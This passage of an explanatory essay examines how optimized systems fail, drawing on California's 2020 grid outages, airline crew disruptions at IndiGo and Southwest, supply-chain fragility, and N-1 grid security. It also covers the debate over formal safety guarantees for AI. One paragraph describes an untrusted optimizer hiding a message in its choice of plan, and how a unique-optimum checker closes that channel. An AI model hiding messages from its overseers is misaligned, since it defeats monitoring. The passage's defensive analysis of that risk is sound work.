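The step runs the solver twice, once to set schedules and once to set prices. Because of an earlier software change meant to keep schedules and prices consistent, CAISO took the final schedules from the pricing run. When supply fell short in that run, the solver relaxed the constraint that supply must equal demand, without cutting exports. The safeguard therefore approved exports that the grid could not support. According to CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring, nearly 3,000 MW of exports without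 contracted capacity behind them then had priority over local demand in each hour with power cuts. CAISO curtailed only about 90 MW of exports on 14 August and 30 MW on 15 August.

The low demand bids were a model gap, and the solver exploited it just as it exploited the missing river temperature in the two-plant town. No proof about the software could have corrected the bids. The relaxed constraint was a different kind of error, which verification could have caught. An engineer could have specified that the reliability step must never approve exports that leave forecast demand uncovered, and any attempt to prove this would have failed because the pricing run could drop the balance constraint. Ordinary operation was much less likely to reveal the fault, since the constraint only needs to be relaxed when supply is short. CAISO found it by reviewing the results after the power cuts.

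The two analyses disagree somewhat about the virtual bids. CAISO, CPUC and CEC list them among the practices that hid the shortage on both days. CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring re-ran the market without them and found that their effect varied by day. On 14 August they had mainly allowed more local demand to clear. On 15 August traders were net buyers, which caused the market to schedule more generation. The clear increase in exports came on 17 August, when there were no power cuts. In its own chronology, however, the monitor says that virtual supply helped exports to clear on both days with cuts. The monitor found no evidence of market manipulation.

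Both analyses conclude that the outages had no single cause. The heatwave was a once-in-35-years event that covered the whole western United States, so California's neighbours had less power to spare. The state's planners had secured enough capacity for the peak of an average year plus 15%, but on 14 August the grid needed 1.3% to 2.5% more than that. Wind and solar output fell by 5,431 MW in the two hours before 6:51 pm, the most difficult moment. Breakdowns and heat took 1,400 to 2,000 MW of gas capacity out of service, and a damaged transmission line in the Pacific Northwest cut possible imports by about 650 MW. The final analysis, which CPUC (2021) announced the following January, again attributed the outages to extreme weather, inadequate planning and market practices.

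It is hard to know how much the software fault mattered. The unsupported exports were about three times the size of the larger power cut, which suggests it mattered a great deal. But the neighbours who bought the power were in the same heatwave, and some of it came back. During the cuts on 14 August, California drew an average of 1,346 MW from other western grids through a shared real-time market. If CAISO had cut the exports, it might have lost some of that help or moved the blackout to another state.

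CAISO corrected the reliability step on 5 September, as another heatwave arrived. Over the next three days, the new rules reduced final exports by up to 1,500 MW from the day-ahead schedules, and nobody in the CAISO area lost power through ordered cuts. The market monitor says the change played an important part in avoiding cuts, although public appeals to save electricity and different market conditions also helped. CAISO's *Market Enhancements for Summer 2021 Readiness* (2021) proposed building on the correction by separating high-priority from low-priority exports.

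### The dispute over physical guarantees

Critics of guaranteed safe AI regard this kind of failure as normal. They argue that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has a complete symbolic description of a physical system. NASA engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof did not cover the rest of the landing, or the possibility of a faulty transistor in the computer. Self-driving cars come with no proof that they will not crash, despite the money and lives at stake. The critics say somebody would already be selling such guarantees if they were practical.

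They add that the most serious AI threats are too complex to model. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, scientists might have to simulate a human body for years, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one deliberately simple cell's life. The simulation would also need accurate starting data, and mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes.

Supporters reply that a model can be safe to rely on without being precise. For example, a careful modeller can enter plant A's capacity as a range. Similarly, a model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can be right without predicting the exact temperature.

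They also say that engineers should design systems to be easy to verify, instead of verifying whatever already exists. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, could reject any sequence that is not on an approved list. The proof would then only have to show that nobody can bypass the list. Biologists would still have to answer the hard scientific question of which sequences belong on it.

The objections about complexity and missing data are much weaker in a narrow operational domain. Engineers know the equations for the flow of electricity, and CAISO's investigation analysed data that tracked generators at intervals as short as four seconds. The safety specification is also easier to write, because it can refer to megawatts and voltages instead of harm to people in general.

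The same is true of the objection about side effects. A programmer may be able to prove that a program never runs two motors against each other, but it is far harder to prove that none of its harmless-looking messages will trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server. That problem is serious for an AI system with internet access, but a dispatch program can take a much narrower range of actions, and a simple filter can reject any output outside the permitted limits.

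An untrusted optimizer might still hide a message in its choice of plan. Supporters propose accepting an answer only if it comes with a proof that it is the unique correct one, so that the system can only supply the answer or withhold it. Hard optimization helps because a checker that requires a unique optimum leaves the optimizer no choice of plan, whereas one that allows a 0.1% optimality gap on a large grid may leave it thousands of acceptable plans.

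Omissions remain a problem even in a narrow domain, and people's decisions are especially hard to model. Supporters of formal guarantees accept that their approach does not suit problems that depend on individual choices, unless those choices average out. In California, the choices of millions of electricity users averaged out fairly well, and the forecast for the 14 August peak was only 1.8% too low. But the total of the demand bids was 7% too low. These bids came from about 70 utilities and other suppliers, who had no obligation to bid for all the power they expected to need.

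Cautious modelling can also leave the operator without a feasible plan. If CAISO had planned for demand 2% above its forecast, it would have covered the 14 August peak, but a more cautious model does not add supply. On a day with too little supply, no plan meets every constraint in a strict model, so the operator must decide which one to relax. The proof therefore has to cover the rules for a shortage, where California's error was, as well as the rules for a normal day.

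Supporters also want the operator to watch for departures from the model and switch to a simpler backup when they occur. The proof holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that it is wrong. Some critics reply that a real guarantee would not need a monitor, which is a fair objection to the word "guarantee" but a weaker objection to the design. In one version, the checker only has to prove that the backup could still recover the system after the next step or two, so the model has to be accurate for a much shorter time.

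Grid operators already have a crude backup of this kind. On 14 August CAISO's reserves fell below the required minimum of about 6% of demand, and operators cut off some customers for about an hour to restore them. The demand bids had been wrong and the reliability step had failed, but the disruption ended the same evening because operators could measure the shortage as it developed and had a blunt but reliable way to reduce demand. Nothing comparable exists for a virus that has already spread, so critics have a much stronger case about viruses than about power grids.

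## What happens when an optimized schedule has no slack?

Grid rules require California's operators to keep spare generating capacity in reserve. A solver that only minimizes cost would never include this reserve, because it goes unused on an ordinary day. Airlines and manufacturers face fewer such rules and largely decide for themselves how much slack to keep. Slack is spare time, staff, stock or capacity that can absorb a disturbance.

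In a model that minimizes cost, slack is waste. A standby airline crew adds to the wage bill and covers no flight, so the optimal plan has no standby crew unless a constraint requires one. The solver cuts spare time on the ground and a week's stock of parts for the same reason. The resulting plan can be exactly right for a day when everything runs on time.

### Two flights and thirty minutes

Suppose an aircraft is due to land from flight 1 at 10:00 and needs 30 minutes for unloading, cleaning and boarding before it operates flight 2. The planner can schedule flight 2 for 10:30, or for 11:00 with a 30-minute buffer. At £50 a minute for the aircraft and crew, the buffer costs £1,500 a day. Flight 1 arrives on time on 70% of days, 20 minutes late on 20% and an hour late on 10%.

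If flight 1 arrives $d$ minutes late and the buffer is $b$ minutes, flight 2 leaves $\max(0, d-b)$ minutes late. Without the buffer, flight 2 is late on three days in ten and its average delay is 10 minutes. With the buffer, it is late on one day in ten and its average delay is 3 minutes. Removing the buffer saves £1,500 in operating costs, so a model that counts only those costs removes it. A model that also charges £100 for each minute of delay still removes it, because the seven extra minutes of average delay add only £700.

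That may be the right decision for two flights. But suppose the aircraft makes six flights a day, with no spare time at the later stops. The delay then carries over to each of the five later flights, so the buffer after flight 1 saves 35 minutes a day across them. Those minutes are worth £3,500, more than twice what the buffer costs. A solver that plans each pair of flights separately would remove the buffer, even though keeping it is better over the aircraft's whole day.

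Crews spread delays further because they don't always stay with their aircraft. If the aircraft goes on to flight 2 while its pilots change to flight 3, one late arrival delays two departures. If each late departure delays two more, 15 flights are late after three rounds, including the first.

Legal limits on working hours then turn delays into cancellations. A pilot scheduled to finish 40 minutes before the legal limit cannot complete the roster after an hour's delay. If no standby pilot is available, the airline cancels a flight, and the next morning an aircraft and a crew are in the wrong city. Optimization makes this more likely because the cheapest roster tends to run close to the legal maximum, just as the cheapest dispatch plan runs plant A at its limit.

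### IndiGo in December 2025

IndiGo holds about two-thirds of India's domestic air travel market. From 3 to 5 December 2025 it cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, affecting more than 300,000 passengers, according to Scroll's *DGCA fines IndiGo Rs 22.2 crore for December flight disruptions*. It normally operated about 2,300 flights a day. On 5 December it operated 706, India's aviation minister told parliament (Naidu (2025), in *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo*).

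New rules on pilots' hours had just taken full effect. India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), issued them in January 2024 and introduced them in two stages, in July and November 2025. They lengthened weekly rest, restricted night landings and limited consecutive night duties. IndiGo had told the DGCA that it would need about 3% more crew, which would have meant roughly 160 extra pilots. Instead, its number of pilots fell by 7%, from 5,463 in March to 5,085 in December, according to government data reported by Hindustan Times.

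Deccan Herald, citing people with direct knowledge of the breakdown, reported that it began on the evening of 2 December, when a fault in the check-in system delayed late-night flights. The delays disrupted a roster that IndiGo had only recently adapted to the new rules, and bad weather, congestion and a new winter timetable added to the disruption. IndiGo's aircraft spent 20 to 25 minutes on the ground between flights, compared with an industry average of 45. Shakti Lumba, a former head of operations at the airline, said that one cancellation would affect at least six flights. In one case, a flight took off with three cabin crew who were meant for another flight, which then could not leave.

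The DGCA's inquiry listed "over-optimisation of operations" among the main causes, along with poor preparation for the new rules and deficiencies in software and management. According to Business Today's *IndiGo flight disruptions*, IndiGo's rosters maximised duty periods and left minimal margins for recovery. They also relied increasingly on dead-heading (flying crew as passengers to where they are needed) and tail swaps (changing the aircraft assigned to a flight). Both practices let an airline use its resources more fully, but they also give a delay more ways to spread from one flight to others.

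The pilot shortage behind the disruption was small. The DGCA found that IndiGo had 65 fewer captains than the new rules required. IBTimes India reports that 2,357 were available and 2,422 were needed, a shortfall of 2.7%. If every captain could have replaced any other, IndiGo might have needed to cancel about 60 flights a day. But *DGCA committee submits report on IndiGo flight disruption in early December* (Patel, 2025) reports that the DGCA had already recorded 170 to 200 cancellations a day when it set up its inquiry, and on 5 December the airline cancelled about 1,600 flights. Some of the cancellations on 5 December were deliberate. Pieter Elbers, then the chief executive, announced that day that IndiGo was resetting its schedule to get crews and aircraft back into position.

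A separate review for the aviation ministry found no shortage. It counted 4,575 pilots for 307 Airbus aircraft in November, 891 more than the 3,684 that global practice would require. Tripathi (2025), in *DGCA committee files report on IndiGo chaos*, concluded that scheduling failures were a likelier trigger than a lack of crew. The benchmark allows six crews of two pilots for each aircraft. It does not distinguish between captains and first officers, so an airline can meet it and still be short of captains. It also does not account for how intensively an airline uses its fleet, and aircraft that spend less time on the ground can fly more and need more pilots. The surplus is therefore compatible with the missing 65 captains, because IndiGo could have had plenty of pilots in total but too few rested captains in the right places.

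### Was the solver to blame?

The official findings do not list a solver as a cause. The Wire (2026) quotes the DGCA on "deficiencies in system software support", but the regulator has not explained publicly what they were, and the full inquiry report is confidential. IBTimes India blames "unadjusted rostering software". If that is right, the program may have kept planning to the old rest rules, and the new rules would be a missing constraint, like the river temperature in the two-plant town. But the IBTimes India report is thin evidence for such a specific claim.

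The findings mainly concern management's choice of objective. The DGCA criticised an "overriding focus on maximising utilisation of crew, aircraft, and network resources". It warned the airline's senior managers, and IndiGo admitted that it had failed to anticipate how many crew the new rules would require. Given this objective and a wrong estimate of crew needs, a solver could have produced a fragile roster without any fault in its search, and so could human planners.

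Naidu told parliament that India's other airlines kept operating smoothly. They faced the same rest rules and winter weather, so IndiGo's thin margins and poor preparation probably explain much of the difference. But IndiGo was far larger than its rivals, and the comparison can't separate the effect of its size from that of its rosters.

Nobody died in the disruption, and IndiGo was operating more than 1,800 flights a day again within a week. The effect on safety rules was more worrying. Deccan Herald reported that the government suspended the new pilot rest rules to help the airline recover, but Naidu told parliament that the safety reforms remained fully in force. The DGCA later fined IndiGo for 68 days of non-compliance with those rules, from 5 December to 10 February. Pilot rest is also a form of slack, because it reduces the risk of mistakes from fatigue. When an operator is too important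 to stop, the government can come under pressure to relax a safety constraint just when crews are under most strain.

### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

A severe winter storm disrupted every large US airline just before Christmas 2022. Most recovered within a few days. But Southwest Airlines cancelled about 16,900 flights over the holiday period and stranded more than two million passengers, according to the US Department of Transportation, which imposed a $140m penalty a year later.

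Southwest said it had been fully staffed for the holiday. The storm made it cancel so many flights at short notice that it lost track of where its crews were. Pilots and flight attendants waited on the phone, sometimes for hours, to report their location and ask for instructions. The airline had software to reassign crews after a disruption, but its managers later said it repaired future flights and could not work through a backlog of past changes. By the time planners had a solution, more cancellations had often made it useless. They ended up matching crews to flights by hand.

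This was a failure of recovery more than of planning. The original schedule might have survived a smaller storm, and the recovery software could find good assignments if it had accurate data on where everyone was. During the crisis that data was out of date, so a faster solver would have helped only if the airline could also have supplied current data.

Slack and fast recovery can partly replace each other. An airline with many spare crews can repair its schedule slowly, while one with very few must find a new plan before the delays spread. Southwest and IndiGo did not manage this in time and created slack by cancelling flights. Southwest cut its schedule to about a third for several days, which freed crews and aircraft to return to their proper places. A grid operator does much the same when it disconnects some customers to keep the power on for the rest.

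IndiGo seems to have had trouble recovering as well. Storyboard18 reported that a panel of DGCA inspectors found weaknesses in the control centre that plans flights and deploys crew. IndiGo then began issuing pilots' rosters only 48 hours in advance. Airlines usually set them about a month ahead, according to Gulf Times.

### Lean supply chains

Manufacturers keep slack as stock. A factory with three days' supply of a part loses two days of production if its supplier stops for five days, whereas a factory with no stock loses all five. Under just-in-time production, parts arrive shortly before the factory needs them, which saves storage space and ties up less money in stock.

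In *Spread Too Thin* (2022), Julio Ortiz, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, compared listed American manufacturers that had adopted just-in-time production with others that had not. The adopters had higher and steadier sales on average, but recessions and natural disasters hit them harder. He also built a model of the whole economy, in which low inventories make firms more valuable in normal times but deepen the fall in output after an unexpected disaster. Firms choose whether to adopt just-in-time production, so other differences between adopters and non-adopters could explain some of the measured difference.

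Natural disasters give cleaner evidence of how shocks spread, because firms don't choose to be hit by them. *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat, 2016) used company filings to link listed American firms to their suppliers over more than three decades. When a major disaster struck a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by two to three percentage points. For each dollar of sales a supplier lost, its customers lost about $2.40. The losses were concentrated among customers of suppliers that made specialised products, which are hard to replace at short notice.

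The Japanese earthquake of March 2011 hurt firms outside the disaster area as well as those inside it. In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Vasco Carvalho, Makoto Nirei and colleagues (2021) used a credit agency's records of which Japanese firms traded with each other to compare outside firms that had links to firms in the disaster area with outside firms that did not. The damage spread to the stricken firms' suppliers and customers, and then to the suppliers and customers of those businesses. The four worst-hit prefectures produced less than 5% of Japan's output, but the researchers estimate that the disaster and its spread reduced national growth by 0.47 percentage points over the following year.

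These two studies measure how far a shock travels between linked firms, but they don't isolate the effect of low inventories. A firm with a large inventory could still suffer if its only supplier of a specialised part closed for months. With a lean inventory, it would have less time to find another supplier.

Car makers ran into this problem in October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes in China. Many of them are simple parts that cost a few cents each, but car makers cannot ship a car without them. Honda stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, and reduced output in the United States and Canada. Stockpiling these parts would have cost little compared with closing an assembly line.

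Matthew Elliott, Benjamin Golub and Matthew Leduc (2022), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, explain how a small loss of reliability can have a very large effect. In a simple version of their model, every firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. Each supply link works with probability $x$, and each supplier is itself able to produce with probability $r$. A firm lacks an input only if both of its sources fail, and it needs both inputs, so

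$$r = \left[1-(1-xr)^2\right]^2.$$

If supply links work 90% of the time, about 97% of firms can produce. At 85%, the share is 86%. Just above 84.4%, it is still 79%, but below that value the equation's only solution is zero, meaning no firm can produce, because each failure causes enough further failures to stop everyone. The equation describes endlessly long supply chains in which every input is essential, so no real economy would collapse this completely or suddenly. But it shows why a long period of good performance may be poor evidence of how close a network is to collapse.

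In the full model, firms can pay to make their links more reliable. Each firm weighs that cost against its own profits and ignores the benefit to everyone further down the chain. Elliott and colleagues show that under some conditions, firms that each optimize correctly for themselves leave the whole network at the edge of collapse, which is always inefficient.

### Highly optimized tolerance

The physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle had already proposed a general theory of this kind of fragility in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999). They argued that a system designed to perform well under expected disturbances becomes very sensitive to unexpected ones and to flaws in its design.

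The main example is a forest. A landowner wants as many trees as possible, but a spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits. If the owner plants at random on a square grid, the yield peaks when trees fill about 59% of the sites. Above that density, a single spark can burn most of the forest. The owner can grow far more trees by choosing where to leave firebreaks. The best design has small blocks where sparks are common and large blocks where they are rare. Most of the fires are then small, but occasionally one is enormous.

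A smaller forest shows the trade-off in numbers. Suppose each half covers 50 hectares and the owner can afford enough firebreaks to make twelve equal-sized or unequal-sized blocks in total, with equal blocks within each half. The left half gets 90% of the sparks, and a fire always burns exactly one block. With $n_L$ blocks on the left and $n_R$ on the right, the average fire burns

$$50\left(\frac{0.9}{n_L}+\frac{0.1}{n_R}\right)$$

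hectares. The table compares four designs when sparks fall as expected and when the pattern reverses, so that the right half gets 90% of them.

| Blocks on the left and right | Average loss, sparks as expected | Average loss, pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 7.0 ha | 23.0 ha |
| 9 and 3 (optimal) | 6.7 ha | 15.6 ha |
| 8 and 4 | 6.9 ha | 11.9 ha |
| 6 and 6 | 8.3 ha | 8.3 ha |

The optimal design burns 20% less than the even design under the expected pattern, but nearly twice as much when the pattern is reversed. IndiGo's history looks similar. Its short ground times worked well enough on ordinary days to make the airline a business school case study, but then new rest rules, a check-in fault and bad weather coincided. However, the theory describes idealised designs, and one airline's bad week can't confirm it. The mixture of many small failures and a few huge ones is also weak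 evidence, because many processes without optimization produce it too.

The forest example also bears on the choice between hard and mild optimization. Moving from nine and three blocks to eight and four raises the expected loss by only 3% but cuts the loss under the reversed pattern by 24%. Near an optimum, small changes to a plan usually raise the expected loss very little, so an operator can often gain a lot of protection for a small increase. A planner who picks at random among designs within 5% of the optimum may not get that protection, because the ten-and-two design is also within that range and is the most fragile of the four. The reliable way to get it is to include the reversed pattern in the optimization problem.

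### Writing slack into the model

Supporters of hard optimization can therefore reply that the problem was the objective rather than the search. If delays matter, the model should include them, and a strong solver will then put spare time where it helps most. In *Optimal Design, Robustness, and Risk Aversion* (2002), Mark Newman, Michelle Girvan and Doyne Farmer gave large fires extra weight in the forest model's objective, and the optimal design then had far fewer disastrous fires. The Dutch railway's model for placing spare minutes in its timetable applies the same idea.

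The simplest way to keep slack in a schedule is to add a constraint, such as at least 15 spare minutes after each flight or 20 standby crews each day. A solver can satisfy the constraint exactly, but someone still has to choose the number. Suppose a standby crew costs £2,000 a day and saves £40,000 whenever it prevents a cancellation. Another crew is then worth having if the chance of needing it on a given day is above 5%.

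That chance depends on how absences occur. Suppose an airline has 100 crews, and 2% are unavailable on an average day. If crews fall ill independently, the airline should keep five on standby, since there is a 5.1% chance that it will need at least five and only a 1.5% chance that it will need at least six. Now suppose that all absences come from fog, which strands 20 crews in the wrong city on one day in ten. The average is still 2%, but the airline should keep 20 crews on standby. If it used a model that had the right average but wrongly assumed independence, it would keep only five, and 15 flights would have no crew on a foggy day.

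The objective also has to include harm to other people. IndiGo's fine was 222 million rupees (about $2.5m), roughly 3% of the 7.5 billion rupees it had refunded to passengers by the time Naidu spoke. Passengers also lost days, and fares on rival airlines rose as much as tenfold, according to Deccan Herald. An airline that minimizes its own costs has no reason to count most of this harm. The DGCA tried to change the incentive by also requiring a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, to be released only as it certifies reforms, including better crew planning.

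Slack written into one plan can disappear from the next. Managers can sell more flights by using idle crews, and a year without serious trouble makes that easier to justify. Regulators can counter this by setting a minimum reserve that the airline may not cut. ETV Bharat's *CCI Anti-Trust Probe* (2026) reports that the government told IndiGo to add reserve crew and that the DGCA cut the airline's winter schedule by 10% until February. Over the whole financial year to March 2026, though, IndiGo added only 330 pilots while operating 18,000 more flights, according to Business Today's *Inside IndiGo’s FY26 hiring gap* (2026).

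Slack has an important advantage over a more detailed model, because the planner does not need to foresee every cause of trouble. A standby captain can replace a colleague delayed by fog, illness, a broken check-in system or a fault nobody has thought of. The planner needs only a reasonable estimate of how many captains might be missing at once, and replacements who are rested, qualified and close enough to reach the aircraft.

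## How do power grids guard optimized dispatch against equipment failure?

Grid operators must keep a minimum amount of slack under a rule called the N-1 criterion, where N is the number of elements in service. The rule requires a grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single listed element, such as a power line, a transformer or a power plant. A solver still searches for the cheapest plan, but only among plans that would keep the grid within its limits after any one of those failures. Engineers call this security-constrained dispatch.

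### Adding power lines to the town

Suppose plant A is outside the two-plant town and supplies it over two identical lines that can each carry 60 MW. Plant B is inside the town and, for this example, can run at any output from 0 to 100 MW.

While both lines work, A can supply all 100 MW, with 50 MW on each line, for £2,000 an hour. If one line trips, all 100 MW moves to the other almost instantly. That puts the second line far above its limit, so its protection disconnects it too, and the town loses power. For the town to keep its power after the loss of either line, A must produce no more than 60 MW. B supplies the other 40 MW, which raises the cost to £3,200 an hour.

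In a real network, the flow from a lost line spreads over many others. Engineers calculate this in advance with two sets of constants. The power transfer distribution factor $PTDF_{\ell,i}$ is the share of each extra megawatt from plant $i$ that flows over line $\ell$. The line outage distribution factor $LODF_{\ell,k}$ is the share of line $k$'s flow that moves to line $\ell$ when $k$ trips. If $f_\ell$ and $f_k$ are the flows before the failure, the flow on line $\ell$ afterwards is

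$$f_\ell^{k} = f_\ell + LODF_{\ell,k}\, f_k,$$

as *Topology-based Approximations for N-1 Contingency Constraints in Power Transmission Networks* (2022) sets out. In the town, each line carries $0.5x_A$ and the outage factor is 1, so the surviving line carries $0.5x_A + 0.5x_A = x_A$. In a larger network, one line might carry 400 MW against a limit of 500 MW while a neighbouring line carries 500 MW. If the outage factor is 0.3, losing the neighbour pushes the first line to 550 MW. The plan fails the test even though no line is overloaded yet.

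The full problem, for plants with outputs $p_i$ and costs $c_i$, total demand $D$ and line limits $F_\ell$, is

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_p\ & \sum_i c_i p_i \\
\text{subject to}\ & \sum_i p_i = D, \qquad p_i^{\min} \le p_i \le p_i^{\max}, \\
& |f_\ell| \le F_\ell \quad \text{for every line } \ell, \\
& |f_\ell + LODF_{\ell,k} f_k| \le F_\ell \quad \text{for every line } \ell \text{ and listed outage } k \ne \ell.
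\end{aligned}$$

All the flows depend linearly on the plants' outputs, so this is still a linear program, and an ordinary solver can find its exact optimum.

The difficulty is the number of constraints. *Fast Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow through Low-Impact and Redundancy Screening* (2019) counts $2L(L+1)$ inequalities for a network with $L$ lines, because each line has a limit in both directions, in the intact grid and after each of the $L$ outages. A grid with 10,000 lines needs about 200 million inequalities for every time interval, most of which can never affect the plan. *Decomposable Formulation of Transmission Constraints for Decentralized Power Systems Optimization* (2020) notes that planners can drop a limit if they know from experience that the flow never comes near it. MISO reduces the size of its daily problem in the same way.

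Covering every pair of simultaneous line failures in the same grid would take about a trillion inequalities, so operators add only selected combinations to their lists.

### Acting before or after the failure

The £3,200 plan is an example of preventive security, in which the plants' outputs have to be acceptable before and after any listed failure without anyone changing them. *AT-SKM-Net* (2026) uses this approach, with a single dispatch for all the outage scenarios.

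Under corrective security, the operator adjusts the plants after a failure. A power line takes time to overheat, so it can often carry more than its normal limit for a few minutes. Suppose each line in the town can carry 80 MW for 15 minutes. Plant A can then produce 80 MW and plant B 20 MW, for £2,600 an hour. If a line trips, the other carries 80 MW while B raises its output by 20 MW and A lowers its output equally. At 2 MW a minute, this takes ten minutes.

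The corrective plan costs £600 an hour less than the preventive one, but it works only if the failure is noticed, B responds, and the 15-minute limit is correct. If B doesn't respond, the operator has to cut off 20 MW of demand before the line overheats. *A Fast and Scalable Iterative Solution of a Socio-Economic Security-Constrained Optimal Power* (2024) includes all these steps in one optimization, with short-term line limits, changes in output after a failure, and a cap on how much demand the operator may disconnect.

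Some models let the solver exceed the security limits but add a penalty to the total cost when it does. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) describes a formulation that penalizes overloads that would follow an outage. Reducing A's output by 1 MW costs the town £30 an hour. If the total penalty for each megawatt of overload is less than that, the cheapest choice is to run A at 100 MW and accept the penalty. The limit is then still in the model but offers no protection.

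### From a blackout to a legal duty

On 9 November 1965, a protective relay near Niagara Falls disconnected one of five lines carrying power from a hydroelectric station towards Toronto. Engineers had set the relay two years earlier, when the line carried much less power. The other four lines took up its load and tripped within seconds, and the power surged into New York State. About 30 million people in Ontario and the northeastern United States lost electricity, some for up to 13 hours.

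Many utilities already planned for single failures, but each followed its own standards. In 1968 the industry founded what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to coordinate them. Compliance remained voluntary. After another blackout affected about 50 million people in 2003, Congress passed a law that made reliability standards enforceable, and the first ones took effect in 2007.

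The European Union put the N-1 criterion into a 2017 regulation. Each grid operator must keep a list of possible failures and check that the rest of the system could cope with each one. The list covers the ordinary loss of one element and some cases where one cause removes several, such as the collapse of a tower that carries two lines. It does not have to cover unrelated failures that happen at the same time. The regulation also gives operators time to take remedial action after a failure, so it permits corrective security.

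### What the margin costs, and whether it is the right size

Part of the cost of the N-1 criterion, which grid operators don't bill separately, comes from congestion, when an expensive plant has to run because cheaper power cannot safely reach customers. Germany's network regulator put the cost of managing congestion at about €2.8bn for 2024. That figure overstates the cost of the criterion in one respect, because some lines would be overloaded even if nothing ever failed, but it also omits the cost of building lines with spare capacity.

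Critics of the rule object that it treats all listed failures alike, however likely they are. Suppose a blackout in the town lasts four hours and costs £10,000 per undelivered megawatt-hour, or £4m in total. The preventive margin costs £1,200 an hour, so it is worth paying for if the chance of a line failure in that hour is above 0.03%, or about one failure every 140 days. If a line fails only once every two years, the town spends £10.5m a year to prevent an expected annual loss of £2m. But during a thunderstorm the chance might be 0.1% an hour, and the margin would prevent an expected loss of £4,000 an hour.

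A probabilistic criterion would account for this difference. *A Fast and Scalable Iterative Solution* weights the cost of each outage by its probability and minimizes the expected total. A town that followed this method would run A alone in calm weather and reduce A's output before a storm.

The operator has to know the probabilities, which are hard to estimate because failures are rare and depend on weather, maintenance and the age of the equipment. If the town's operator estimates the storm risk at 0.01% an hour when it is really 0.1%, the solver removes the margin to save £1,200 and exposes the town to an expected loss of £4,000. The solver will remove margins most readily where the operator has underestimated the risk, which is another case of model exploitation. The N-1 criterion wastes money on calm days, but it uses no probabilities, so a solver can't exploit errors in them. An operator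 can reduce the danger by keeping the criterion as a minimum and using probabilities only to add protection.

### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

The criterion also covers the sudden loss of a power plant. When generation falls below demand, the grid's frequency drops, and other sources have to make up the difference within seconds. On 9 August 2019, Britain's system operator held enough reserve to cover the largest single loss it expected, 1,000 MW.

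At 4:52 pm, lightning struck a power line north of London. The line's protection cleared the fault in about a tenth of a second, and the line was back in service about 20 seconds later. But the disturbance disrupted the control system of the Hornsea offshore wind farm, which lost 737 MW of output. A steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant also stopped, removing 244 MW, and small generators around the country disconnected from the grid, removing about 500 MW more.

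The combined loss was almost 1,500 MW, well above the secured amount. Even so, the frequency had stopped falling and was starting to recover when a gas turbine at Little Barford also tripped, about a minute after the lightning. The frequency then fell to 48.8 Hz, against a normal 50 Hz, and automatic equipment disconnected about 5% of demand to keep the rest supplied. More than a million customers lost power. Supplies were back within 45 minutes, but some trains had shut down automatically because of the low frequency. Many needed a technician to restart them, and the disruption lasted for hours.

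Securing the grid against the largest single loss makes sense if plants fail independently. Two plants that each trip five times a year at random would trip within a minute of each other about once in 10,000 years. But the losses at Hornsea and Little Barford had a common cause, a lightning strike on a power line. Losing that line was the kind of failure operators routinely plan for, and the grid could easily manage without it, but the operator had not expected the other equipment to react as it did.

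### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Estimates of the number of people affected range from 47 million (Morão, *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, 2026) to 60 million (*Reassessing Clean Power 2030 Pathway Using Real Time Records*, 2026). Press reports linked at least seven deaths to the blackout, including three members of a family in Galicia who died from generator fumes. The blackout was deadly, but it was a disruption rather than a catastrophe because power returned within a day.

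ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (ENTSO-E, 2026), which summarises the final report, calls it the first of its kind and the most severe blackout in Europe for more than 20 years. The cause was excessive voltage, which engineers had studied much less than voltage collapse, in which the voltage falls too low. *The overvoltage-driven blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on 28th April 2025* (Rouco Rodríguez, Echavarren Cerezo and Lobato Miguélez, 2026) notes that the scientific literature has widely discussed voltage collapse.

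Voltage depends on reactive power, the energy that does no useful work but flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid to sustain electric and magnetic fields. Supplying more reactive power in an area raises the voltage there, and absorbing it lowers the voltage, so grid operators need equipment that can do both.

In the half hour before the Iberian blackout, power flows and frequency oscillated across the grid. Operators responded by connecting more lines, cutting exports to France and changing the settings of a direct-current link. The oscillations died down, but the voltage rose. A lightly loaded high-voltage line can produce more reactive power than it absorbs, so connecting lines and reducing the flow on them can both raise the voltage (Albustami and Taha, 2025, *The Iberian Blackout*).

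During the last minute, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. These plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. At the proportion Albustami and Taha use, the reduction would have cut absorption by about 100 MVAr, the unit of reactive power. The plants therefore absorbed less reactive power just when the grid most needed them to absorb it.

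At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected plants that were producing 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power, and the voltage rose further. About 19 seconds later 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and a second after that another 928 MW disconnected in five provinces, according to the expert panel's media briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). The high voltage then tripped more generators. Each one that tripped stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at nearby generators. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected, and within seconds the whole system had collapsed.

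The first three losses added up to 2,010 MW. EPRI (2025), a research institute for the electricity industry, reports that reserves were sufficient for about that much, the loss of 2,000 MW or two nuclear units. Those reserves replace lost generation, but the grid needed something to absorb reactive power.

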